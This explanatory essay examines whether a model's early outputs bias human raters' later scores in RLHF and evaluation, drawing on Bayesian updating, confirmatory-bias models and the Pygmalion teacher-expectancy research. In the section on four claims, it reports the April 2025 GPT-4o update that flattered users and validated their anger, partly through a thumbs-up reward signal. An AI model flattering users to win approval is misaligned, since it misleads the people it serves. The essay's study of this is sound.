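# Can a Model's Early Behavior Bias How Its Human Overseers Rate It Later?

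## How people rate AI models, and where an expectation could enter

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on people to judge what the models produce. These people include paid annotators, outside experts, and many ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Developers use the judgments to decide which model to release. They also train models on these judgments, through a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so that the next version gives more of the answers people liked.

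Anyone who scores or compares outputs in this way is a *rater*. A rater may have an *expectation*, a belief about the model's quality formed before seeing the output. If a model's first answers were poor, a rater who saw them might score its later answers lower than someone new to the model would score the same answers. Researchers have debated for decades whether a similar effect occurs between teachers and pupils, but few have tested for it directly with AI models. How much an expectation could affect ratings depends a good deal on how the ratings are made.

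### How raters give their verdicts

The simplest method is to show a rater one answer and ask for a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical scale, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for a correct, clear and notably helpful one. For training, developers more often use preference comparisons, in which the rater sees two answers to the same prompt, picks the better one and usually indicates how much better it is.

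Many projects collect both individual scores and comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA gathered from more than 6,400 annotators. Each rater scored both answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then compared them on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better) and wrote a short justification. Three to five people rated each pair independently.

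According to Lambert, raters of conversations normally judge only the answer to the final prompt, but some projects ask them to choose an answer at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen answer. In a safety test from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 25 testers with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement talked to two models in parallel and tried to get help planning violent attacks. They compared the models throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end.

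Reviewers of finished work don't see how it was produced. For *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project on AI research agents, three evaluators each compared 30 pairs of completed reports on evidence, citations and overall quality. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI systems' deliverables, such as floor plans and 3D models, with a human professional's and concludes that human judges are still necessary.

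In surveys, people give a looser judgment, their opinion of a model after a period of use. Anthropic lists an internal model use survey among the evaluations in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Answers to this kind of survey depend on which sessions the rater remembers, and raters select those without noticing.

### From ratings to training

A model in training writes far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number (a standard formula links the gap between the two numbers to the probability of a preference). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring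 answers more likely. Lambert notes that even where raters marked eight degrees of preference, developers reduced the marks to a win or a loss before training the reward model. The resulting data doesn't record why a rater chose an answer, so a preference that came from an old grudge looks the same as one that came from reading the text.

AI systems now supply much of this feedback at far lower cost. Human judgment still matters most for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing an engaging story, an example from Wang and colleagues.

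Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the assumptions behind the rating procedure. It assumes that a person has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the truth when people disagree. They accept this as a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better. But they argue that on ambiguous or value-laden questions, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is in view, and that the order of presentation can influence the result. An expectation formed from a model's earlier behavior could also influence it, although this extends their argument.

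Raters also change their minds for no visible reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. So a rater judging the same work differently on two occasions isn't enough to show bias. Evidence that an expectation affected ratings would need to show a shift in a predictable direction, across enough raters for random variation to average out.

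### What a rater knows about the source

A rater may know the model's name, its version, what it wrote earlier and what colleagues think of it. People who collect preference data often hide the name. NVIDIA told its raters only that they would see "two responses from different AI models" and had them skip any prompt about the assistant's own identity, which also kept the answers from revealing the name. The answers came from 17 models, so a rater had little chance to form an impression of any one of them. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, compared two OpenAI models by having 490 evaluators hold 850 conversations with a "Model A" and a "Model B". It randomly swapped the labels between conversations so that evaluators could not use them to carry an impression of a model from one conversation to the next.

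Developers save a model at many points in its training, and each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. A rater who knows that today's answers come from a later checkpoint may expect an improvement and therefore see one. The clearest report of hiding the version from raters is in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where three annotators compared a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

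The laboratories' own documents are less helpful. OpenAI states that both models in the attack-planning test were anonymous, but not whether the more than 70 experts on Microsoft's red team, who spent several weeks on "multiple checkpoints" of the new model, knew which checkpoint they were testing. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers do "preference selection" and that it takes snapshots during training, but its passages on these two practices do not cover what the workers learn about the snapshot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes informal "vibe checks" on each new model before launch by internal experts, who presumably know that the model is new. None of these three documents states whether raters know which checkpoint they are rating.

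Raters can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, saved the 620 answers without the models' names, and then rated them over several weeks. A participant who remembered an answer, or had noticed a model's writing style, may have known which model they were rating.

It is also hard to check old data for such effects. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that the available datasets usually lack any record of what a rater had seen before. A study of expectations would need that record. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on stress among annotators, and they propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but have not measured an effect.

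### Three routes from early behavior to a later rating

An expectation could enter most simply when the same rater meets the model again. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks, and mentions that the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages. A rater who stays throughout could meet a model and its successors many times. Lambert lists it as an open question whether repetitive labeling shifts a rater's preferences. If raters aren't told which model wrote a response, an expectation about that model can affect their ratings only if they recognize its style. Customers with early access know which model they are testing. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, the Shopify engineer Ben Lafferty compares the Claude Opus 4.6 trial with earlier ones and calls it one of the first that left no substantial feedback to give.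 His report may be accurate, but he knew which model he was judging and had earlier trials in mind.

A model's early turns can also affect how raters judge its later turns in the same conversation. Hiding the model's name doesn't prevent this, because the rater still sees how it behaved earlier. OpenAI's attack-planning testers, who rated as they went along and again at the end, could have been influenced this way. Some of this influence is legitimate. In its guidelines, NVIDIA told raters to evaluate only the final turn, but to check it for contradictions with earlier ones. In NVIDIA's dataset, a model from a pool of 17 wrote each earlier assistant turn, and two different models from the same pool wrote the two final answers, so at least one of those answers always followed a turn that another model had written. A rater who was still annoyed by that turn could have given the wrong model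 a lower rating. Something similar can happen within a single answer. Lambert mentions "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has too much weight in the preference.

Finally, a rater who has never used a model can learn its reputation from other people. Scale AI, one of NVIDIA's two vendors, gives its workers moderated community discussion channels. Anthropic's staff discussed Claude Mythos Preview on Slack, according to *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card. Opinions could spread in both places, but neither case includes evidence that a colleague's opinion changed a rating. It is easier to believe that private impressions are unsteady enough to be swayed. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes working with a model that seems slightly off as "trying to convince yourself that a model is either good or bad".

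### Four effects, and one coding assistant

Psychologists have several names for the ways a rating might go wrong, and the differences between them affect what an experiment can prove. For example, a rater might try a new coding assistant on Monday and see it either find a stubborn bug at the first attempt or break a program that used to work. On Tuesday she asks it for a small repair.

Suppose Tuesday's repair is the same, character for character, after either Monday. If she gives it a 4 after the good Monday and a 3 after the bad one, she shows *expectation bias*, meaning her belief has changed her rating even though the quality of the work is the same.

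Now suppose the bad Monday has made her expect less of the assistant. On Tuesday she types a one-line request and doesn't bother to attach the error message. With less information, the assistant writes a worse repair, and she gives it a 3. This time the score is accurate, because her expectation has lowered the assistant's actual performance. This is called an *expectancy effect*, or self-fulfilling prophecy. A user in a live conversation can cause one, but a paid annotator who reads two ready-made answers cannot cause one in those answers, since they existed before she had any opinion of them.

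A *halo effect* is the spread of a general or earlier impression to judgments that it should not affect. After the good Monday, she might also rate the assistant's explanations as clearer and its claims as more honest, although the bug had no bearing on either. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes a case where this could happen within a single job. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model of the same room, and a judge who liked the picture might well rate the 3D model more leniently. Halo effects and expectation bias overlap. She can feel warmly about the assistant without predicting anything about its next answer, but a raised score on Tuesday isn't enough to tell which bias was at work.

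To show an *order effect*, two raters must see the same good session and the same bad session in opposite orders and still reach different verdicts. Comparing someone who had the good Monday with someone who had the bad one isn't enough, because they have seen different evidence and ought to disagree about the assistant as a whole. The effect is *primacy* if the earlier session counts too much and *recency* if the later one does. Recency would work against a lasting first impression, because a recent success would make up for more early failure than it should.

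### Four claims to test separately

The suspicion that early behavior biases later ratings bundles together four claims. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. *Early behavior forms an expectation.* A researcher can test this by asking raters what they expect before they see the next output.
2. *The expectation changes ratings of identical work.* This requires the same output, shown to raters with different histories.
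3. *The change lasts.* Raters have to go on rating for a while. If the gap between those who had a good start and those who had a bad one does not fade as further evidence arrives, the result is *lock-in*.
4. *The change reaches training or decisions.* Someone has to follow the ratings onward, into a reward model or a choice about release, and see whether the outcome differs.

Ratings do affect both how models are trained and whether they are released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes probably contributed to the problem. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users.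 It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started and called the decision to launch a mistake.

OpenAI's account contains no evidence that an expectation distorted either group's judgment. The users may have enjoyed the flattery the first time they saw it. The testers were experienced model designers with a firm idea of how the model should behave, and in this case that background improved their judgment.

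## When a first impression is a fair guess, and when it is a bias that lasts

The OpenAI testers who sensed a problem with GPT-4o had experience to go on, and judging by experience is generally reasonable. A coding assistant that broke a program on Monday is more likely to break another on Tuesday than one that has never failed, so it makes sense for a user to consider that failure before trusting it with an important job. Teachers' expectations of pupils are often accurate for the same reason. But a rating is supposed to measure only how good one output is, and a rater's beliefs about the model can bias that rating even when they help predict how the model will perform.

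### What a good forecaster does with the past

The usual standard for revising a belief is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much new evidence should change it. When each task ends in success or failure, applying the rule can amount to averaging the real results with imagined ones that represent the forecaster's first expectation. The more firmly she holds that expectation, the more imagined results it counts for. Suppose she expects the assistant to succeed 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of five tasks. One success raises her expectation to 75%, since (5 × 0.7 + 1)/6 = 0.75, while one failure lowers it to 58%. After 40 successes in 45 tasks, she should expect 87%. If she had started from 40% instead of 70%, she would now expect 84%, so her starting point makes little difference after that many tasks.

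In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) estimated the strength of people's first impressions of a simulated AI assistant. Before people worked with the assistant, the researchers asked them what they would believe about it after one correct answer, and what they would believe after one wrong answer. The closer the two replies were, the stronger the starting belief. For the forecaster above, the replies differ by one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Someone whose replies differed by only 5 points would be giving her first impression as much weight as the results of 19 tasks.

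Bayes' rule also makes the order of the evidence irrelevant. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, illustrates this with a manager who receives the same two reports on each of two new workers, one about a task done well and one about a task done badly, but in opposite order. The manager should end up thinking equally well of both workers. Likewise, whether an assistant's bad work came on Monday and its good work on Tuesday, or the reverse, shouldn't affect a rater's opinion of it, as long as the model hasn't changed. If a developer replaces the model overnight, Tuesday's work is better evidence about the new version than Monday's, and a rater who quickly discounts Monday's work may be reasoning well.

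### Why a rating should leave the forecast out

A simple way to write down what an expectation does to a score is

rating = w × (quality seen) + (1 − w) × (expectation)

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the rater gives to the output in front of her. Take an answer whose true quality is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and let w be 0.8. A rater who has had a good start with the model and expects a 6 will give it 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. A rater who has had a bad start and expects a 3 will give it 3.8. Both saw the same answer and saw it correctly, so the difference of 0.6 is pure expectation bias. (The 0.8 is only an illustration. Real raters may give their expectations more weight than this, or none.)

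This blending can be reasonable because a rater never sees quality perfectly, and when she is unsure, it makes sense to rely partly on what she already knows. Suppose the model's outputs typically vary by one point around their average, and her readings typically miss the true quality by half a point. If she knows the average, her best estimate of an output gives a weight of 0.8 to her reading and 0.2 to the average. This lowers her expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. So a rater has good reason to blend if she works alone and nobody will combine her score with others.

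The defense fails when the scores are averaged, as people who collect ratings nearly always do. With 25 independent raters who ignore their expectations, the individual errors of half a point mostly cancel, and the average typically lands within about 0.1 of the true 4. If all 25 expect a 6, their average settles near 4.4, and adding a thousand more raters like them only brings it closer to 4.4. Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater but not an error they share, and raters who read the same launch announcement or had the same bad first week may well share one. The 0.6 gap between a group with a good start and a group with a bad start therefore remains at any sample size.

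Blending also gives the first impression far more weight than a forecaster would. In an average of 100 blended ratings, a fixed expectation still makes up 20% of the result. A Bayesian who considered the impression as informative as five outputs would, after 100 outputs, give it a weight of 5/105, or less than 5%. A developer who wants a forecast can compute one from unblended ratings and whatever else she knows about the model. But to work out the quality of the outputs from blended ratings, she would need to know each rater's expectation and how much weight it had.

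Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, make a similar distinction, using the example of an exam. They think a teacher can reasonably interpret an unclear answer in light of the student's earlier work. The mistake is to then treat the resulting grade as further evidence of the student's ability, because that counts the earlier work twice. Similarly, a rater who can't tell whether an assistant's terse explanation is elegant or lazy may fairly use what she knows of the assistant to interpret it. But if she decides it is lazy and gives it a 3, she shouldn't treat that 3 as further evidence that the assistant is lazy.

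Even an accurate expectation distorts some ratings. If a model's outputs average 4, a rater who expects a 4 will get the average right, but she will rate an output worth 2 as 2.4 and one worth 6 as 5.6, so the best and worst outputs will look more alike than they are. An expectation that was accurate for last month's version can also be wrong for this month's. If the average quality rises from 3 to 4, raters who still expect a 3 will report an average of 3.8 and miss a fifth of the improvement.

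### Testing whether the gap closes

A gap of 0.6 between two groups' ratings matters much less if it disappears within an afternoon. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would randomly assign raters to a good or bad start, then show everyone the same outputs and track the gap over time.

If the raters update by Bayes' rule, the difference must shrink. Suppose the first impression carries as much weight as five outputs, and one group begins by expecting a 6 and the other a 3. After n further outputs, the gap between their expectations is 3 × 5/(5 + n). It starts at 3 and falls to 1.5 after five outputs and 0.3 after 45. People may learn more slowly. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI assistant moved at roughly half the Bayesian rate. A simple way to represent this is to count each new output as half an observation, which changes the gap to 3 × 5/(5 + n/2). The table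 shows both versions and the resulting gap in ratings when w is 0.8.

| Further outputs seen | Gap in expectations, each output counts in full | Gap in expectations, each output counts for half | Gap in ratings, full | Gap in ratings, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
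| 90 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A slow learner eventually reaches the same point, but needs exactly twice as many outputs. With lock-in, the gap levels off above zero or widens.

A very stubborn first impression can look like lock-in. If it carried as much weight as 200 outputs, a gap in expectations of 2.4 would remain after 45 outputs, and the line would look almost flat in a short experiment. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to keep the raters rating for long enough, or fit a curve that includes a floor and check whether the estimated floor is above zero. An average can also hide people who behave differently. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers reanalyzed their data and traced part of the apparent slowness to reports that did not change at all. If some of those people's beliefs were fixed, their gap would never close, even if the average gap shrank.

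The double counting that Rabin and Schrag warn about also makes the gap close more slowly. Suppose the rater who gave 3.8 to an answer worth 4 forgets that her expectation already affected the score, and learns from the 3.8 as if it were the answer's real quality. With the same starting values, the gap in expectations after 45 outputs is then 0.48 instead of 0.30. The gap still fades, because a rater whose score always moves at least part of the way towards what she sees will eventually correct her view. Lock-in happens only if evidence against her view stops affecting her at all, or if she counts it in the view's favor.

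### When contrary evidence gets misread

Rabin and Schrag modeled people who do that. A person starts out undecided between two hypotheses, which for a rater could be that a model is good or that it is poor. Each output is a signal that points to the truth with probability θ, which is above one half. Once she leans one way, she misreads a signal against her view as a signal for it with probability q, but she never misreads a signal that agrees with her. She doesn't know that she misreads signals, and otherwise she follows Bayes' rule.

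Suppose θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and a rater has wrongly concluded that a good model is poor. A quarter of the model's outputs are bad, and she reads those correctly. The rest are good, but she misreads half of them as bad. She therefore perceives 62.5% of the outputs as bad, so on average more evidence makes her more confident in her mistake. In general, a wrong belief can last forever if q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third when θ = 0.75.

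With these numbers, a person who starts out undecided has a 13% chance of ending up permanently certain of the wrong answer. That chance rises to 48% if the first signal is wrong and falls to about 2% if it is correct. So if two equally fair-minded raters judged the same good model, one who happened to see a bad output first would be about 25 times as likely as one who saw a good output first to become permanently certain that the model is bad.

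Those figures assume that the model keeps producing occasional bad outputs. A model that starts badly but then produces only good outputs has better prospects. A rater who misreads fewer than half of those good outputs will always recover from the bad start. At a misreading rate of 40%, she needs an average of five good outputs to return to neutral after one bad one, and 15 after three. If she misreads more than half, she may never recover. At a rate of 60%, she has a one-in-three chance of never recovering after one bad output, and about a 70% chance after three.

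The model is deliberately crude. For instance, it keeps the misreading rate constant, although Rabin and Schrag think it reasonable to expect people with stronger beliefs to misread more. Its more useful lesson may be that lock-in is more likely when work is open to interpretation. A teacher can read an ambiguous answer as creative or stupid, depending on what she already thinks of the pupil, but she has much less room to interpret a multiple-choice answer. Similarly, a rater has little to interpret when code passes or fails a set of tests, but much more when judging an essay or a piece of advice.

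Weak evidence can also allow a wrong first impression to last. If each signal is right only 55.1% of the time and a person starts with 60% confidence in the wrong hypothesis, a misreading rate of one third gives her nearly an 80% chance of never overturning it. Raters who compare two models of almost equal quality get evidence about this weak, since any single comparison provides very little information about which model is better.

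The most direct evidence that Rabin and Schrag cite for their assumption is an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983), in which 70 undergraduates estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some watched a film of her in a comfortable suburb, and others watched one of her in a poor inner-city neighborhood. Students who saw only these films put her at grade levels of 4.29 and 3.90, respectively. Other students from each group also watched the same second film, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success, and their estimates were 4.67 and 3.71. The gap more than doubled after identical evidence, whereas any version of the averaging rule would have made it smaller. But the students' expectations came from the girl's surroundings rather than her earlier work, and one extra film isn't enough to show whether the gap would have lasted.

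*First Impressions* (Rangel and Shi, 2020) examines how new teachers' first classes in North Carolina affected their later ratings of pupils. Rangel and Shi compared teachers' ratings of fourth- and fifth-graders with machine-scored tests of the same skills, for up to three years after each teacher's first class. In some teachers' first classes, black pupils scored far below their white classmates. These teachers were later less likely to overrate black pupils relative to white classmates, but no more likely to underrate them. The weakest black pupils in the first class influenced the later ratings, but the strongest did not. Rangel and Shi take this as a sign of confirmatory bias, because a teacher with no prior leaning should have learned from both. The later pupils were different children, so the closest parallel is a rater who judges a new model by its predecessor. Agnew, Bateman and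 colleagues studied impressions of individual advisers in an experiment on financial advice. Their results support the idea that people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe about an adviser.

### When the latest output counts most

Other research raises almost the opposite worry, that people forget the beginning too quickly. Its best-known model is the belief-adjustment model of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in which a person shifts their current opinion a little with each piece of evidence. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the general form, in which the new belief is the old belief plus a weight times the difference between the strength of the evidence and a reference point. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe the model's contrast effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. The higher someone's current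 opinion, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

A small example shows how this produces recency. Suppose a rater's opinion of a model starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each bad output halves her opinion, and each good output moves it halfway to 1. If she sees a bad output and then a good one, her opinion falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If she sees the good output first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. The evidence is the same in both cases, but her opinion ends higher when the good output comes last.

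So a bad start followed by steady good work should do little lasting harm when a rater scores outputs one at a time. In the example, the gap between a rater who saw a bad first output and one who saw a good first output is 0.5. It halves with every good output that follows, falling to about 0.06 after three. A Bayesian rater who gave the first impression as much weight as five outputs would need five more outputs to halve the gap, another 10 to halve it again, and another 20 to halve it a third time.

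The prediction depends on when the rater gives her opinion. Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* reports that, for short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency (later items count more) if people give a judgment after every item, and primacy (earlier items count more) if they give a single judgment at the end. In complex tasks, they expected recency either way. A bad start should therefore hurt a model most when a rater gives one overall verdict after a short, simple session.

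Qiao and Lagnado tested the theory with a criminal case and eight pieces of evidence, four from each side. Among people who gave a judgment after every piece, those who heard the prosecution last put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average, and those who heard the defense last put it at 0.48. People who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no reliable order effect, although the theory predicts recency for a task this complex. Asking for judgments less often removed the effect, at least in this task, which is encouraging for anyone who collects ratings.

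Other studies have found recency when the evidence is mixed. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports it even among people who had received training meant to help them. Experience does not reliably prevent order effects either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of the evidence affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones. One possible cause of recency is that people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs when they see a new item, which should produce recency according to *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*.

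Sarnoff's experiment suggests that all this may describe a minority of people. Participants saw four signals one after another and had to guess which of two states had produced them. Only a quarter to a third showed order effects. Those people overreacted when the last signal contradicted the rest, and their estimates ended up 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the contradiction came earlier. Sarnoff also gave participants the same starting belief as a ready-made number. The other participants, who were the majority, reacted less to a contradictory signal, and more to an agreeing one, when they had built up the belief themselves than when they had been given it. A rater who has watched a model fail may therefore be harder to win over than one who has only heard that it is poor, even if both expect the same score.

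The two models conflict less than they seem to. Sarnoff told participants how reliable each signal was, so they had little to misread. Rabin and Schrag's mechanism needs ambiguity, so recency in a guessing game is weak evidence against lock-in among people who rate essays. Both tendencies can also appear in the same people. *First Impression Bias* (2020) suggests that stock analysts give more weight to their earliest and most recent experiences than to those in between. After a good week, a rater like that would partly forgive a model for a bad start, but would still rate it lower than someone who hadn't seen the bad start.

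### Knowing a model's habits

A rater's experience with a model can make her scores more accurate. For example, a rater who knows that an assistant tends to invent function names will check every one, and may catch an invented name that a newcomer would miss. She would then correctly give the response a lower score than the newcomer would.

She has a point, but it doesn't justify adding an expectation to the score. Knowing where to look makes her perception of quality, the first term of the rating formula, more accurate. Expecting a 3 pulls the score towards 3 whatever she finds. An experimenter could separate the two by giving experienced raters and newcomers a mix of clean outputs and outputs with a planted invented name. If the experienced raters only know where to look, they will score the faulty outputs lower than the newcomers do and the clean ones about the same. If they also expect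 bad work, they will mark down the clean outputs too. A rougher check, without an experiment, is to ask the rater to point to the fault. If it is real, a newcomer who sees it should agree to lower the score.

This kind of knowledge can still make a comparison between two models unfair. Suppose each model has a fault in 20% of its outputs. A rater who knows the habits of one model finds 90% of its faults but only half of the other's. She will report faults in 18% of the outputs from the model she knows and in 10% of the outputs from the other. Although every fault she reports is real, it would be wrong to conclude that the model she knows is worse. Rabin and Schrag count such selective scrutiny among the causes of confirmatory bias. The remedy is to write the known habits down as a checklist and apply it equally to both models, which also lets new raters use what the experienced rater has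 learned.

Some of what an experienced rater knows won't fit on a checklist. The GPT-4o testers were right, but their unease was vague and hard to turn into an instruction for other raters. Nobody could tell from one low score whether it came from a hunch like theirs or from a grudge against the model. The difference should show over many outputs, because a rater with a grudge would mark down sound outputs as well as the ones that later turn out to be faulty.

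## Do teachers' expectations change what pupils achieve?

A teacher with a low opinion of a pupil can mark the pupil's essay harshly. The teacher can also stop asking the pupil difficult questions, so that the pupil learns less. Most research on teachers' expectations is about effects on learning like this, called expectancy effects, rather than biased marking.

The best-known study grew out of work with rats. According to *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in an article that if rats became brighter when people expected them to, children might too. Lenore Jacobson, the principal of an elementary school in South San Francisco, wrote to him offering to help.

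### The "bloomers" of Oak School

In May 1964 the pupils at Jacobson's school took an existing intelligence test that their teachers were unlikely to recognize. The teachers believed it was a new Harvard test for spotting children about to have an intellectual spurt. That autumn Rosenthal and Jacobson gave each of the 18 teachers a list of one to nine "bloomers" in the new class. They had picked about 20% of the pupils at random, so the label was the only systematic difference between the bloomers and their classmates. The children took the test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966.

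Rosenthal and Jacobson based the main results of *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) on the change in pupils' IQ between the first test and the one in May 1965.

| Grade | Number of bloomers | Bloomers' average gain | Classmates' average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
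| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

Chance would produce an overall difference of 3.8 points or more about 2 times in 100. Most of the difference came from the 19 bloomers in the first two grades, 47% of whom gained at least 20 points, compared with 19% of their classmates.

The detailed results are harder to explain. The bloomers' advantage was seven points on the reasoning part of the test and two on the verbal part. In the middle reading track, girls with the label gained 42 more reasoning points than girls without it, while boys with the label gained 12 fewer than other boys. Rosenthal then repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two Midwestern schools and found no advantage in total IQ. This time, the label helped boys on reasoning, and girls did worse with it. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this reversal in a footnote,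 said they had no ready explanation, and accepted that the Oak School results were not universal.

### What the critics found in the data

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the test could not have been measuring the youngest children's intelligence. Children entering first grade averaged an IQ of 58, and one class averaged 31, in an otherwise ordinary school. The Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971) reports his conclusion that a test giving such results should be discarded.

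Richard Snow, an educational psychologist at Stanford, reached a similar view in *Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969), his review of the book. He points out that the test had no norms (scores from a reference group, needed to convert raw marks into an IQ) below 60 or above 160, yet one child had reasoning IQs of 17, 148, 110 and 112 on the four occasions, and another had verbal IQs of 183, 166, 221 and 168. The teachers tested their own classes. About 20% of the pupils who took the first test later dropped out, and the book did not directly address how their absence affected the averages. The results from the other test dates also differed markedly from those of May 1965.

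Random selection should spread strange scores over both groups. But first grade had only seven bloomers, so one child who goes from 17 to 110 adds 13 points to their average gain. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists five bloomers with extreme gains, including one from 17 to 110 and one from 111 to 208, and reports that the difference between the groups disappears without them. Leaving out these five while keeping the other children's extreme gains biases the comparison against the bloomers. So the result was fragile, but this doesn't show that the label had no effect.

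Snow's most awkward point was that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists and said they had hardly glanced at them. It is hard to see how a label that a teacher barely read could raise a child's IQ over most of a school year. The label might have influenced teachers for the first few days before they forgot it, but Rosenthal and Jacobson had not observed the classrooms, so nobody could check.

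Rosenthal and Jacobson gave Snow and his colleague Janet Elashoff full access to the original data. In their 1971 reanalysis, Elashoff and Snow argued that the study could not support the claims people were making for it.

### Rosenthal's reply

Rosenthal answered the critics in print, but his side answered them better with later research. In 1978 he and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. According to Jussim, only about a third of the attempts to demonstrate a self-fulfilling prophecy succeeded. Critics concluded that the effect was unreliable. Defenders replied that if there were no effect, only about 5% of the attempts would have succeeded by chance.

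The defenders have the stronger argument, even though journals prefer to publish successes. A third of the 345 studies, or 115, succeeded. For chance to produce that many successes at a rate of 5%, researchers would need to have run 2,300 studies and left almost 2,000 unpublished. A preference for successes could still make the average effect look bigger than it is, and the 345 studies did not settle whether expectations can change IQ, the claim that made Oak School famous.

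### Eighteen experiments on IQ

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments in which researchers tried to raise teachers' expectations of certain pupils and later measured the pupils' IQ. Raudenbush compared the experiments using the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, a *d* of 0.1 is 1.5 points.

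The average effect was 0.11, or less than two IQ points. Individual experiments ranged from −0.13 to 0.55, with Oak School at 0.21. Whether the average differed reliably from zero depended on the statistical test, and it did not in the test that gave more weight to larger experiments.

Raudenbush thought the average was misleading because the experiments differed widely in how long teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information. In the four experiments where teachers received it before spending any time with the pupils, the average effect was 0.32, or about five IQ points. After one week of contact it was 0.26, and after two weeks it was 0.08. In the eight experiments where teachers had known the pupils for more than two weeks, it was −0.04. The number of weeks of contact accounted for more than half of the variation among the 18 results.

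The most likely reason is that teachers who knew their pupils didn't believe what the researchers told them. In one experiment, the researchers planted the expectation after about 19 weeks, and 61% of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect the children to improve. Some explained that they already knew what the children could do.

Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to put more effort into the deception. One of them falsified earlier grades and teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores, and in another experiment the principal met the teachers individually to stress how important the IQ results were. A label planted in spring also has less time to affect pupils before the school year ends. Each of the early time points had only three or four experiments, so one unusual result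 could change an average a good deal.

Raudenbush could also check Thorndike's suspicion that teachers had coached the bloomers during the final test. Among experiments with at most two weeks of prior contact, the average effect was 0.34 when the tester knew which children had the label and 0.21 when the tester did not. In one experiment that deliberately varied this, the effect was 0.85 with informed testers and 0.19 with uninformed ones. Testers' knowledge of the labels may well have inflated some results, perhaps including Oak School's, but it doesn't explain all of them.

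### A label against two weeks in the classroom

Telling someone who rates AI models something like "this is the improved checkpoint" is equivalent to giving a teacher a bloomer label for a pupil. The 18 experiments suggest that such a remark would most influence a rater who had never used the model, and would have very little effect on one who had worked with it for a month.

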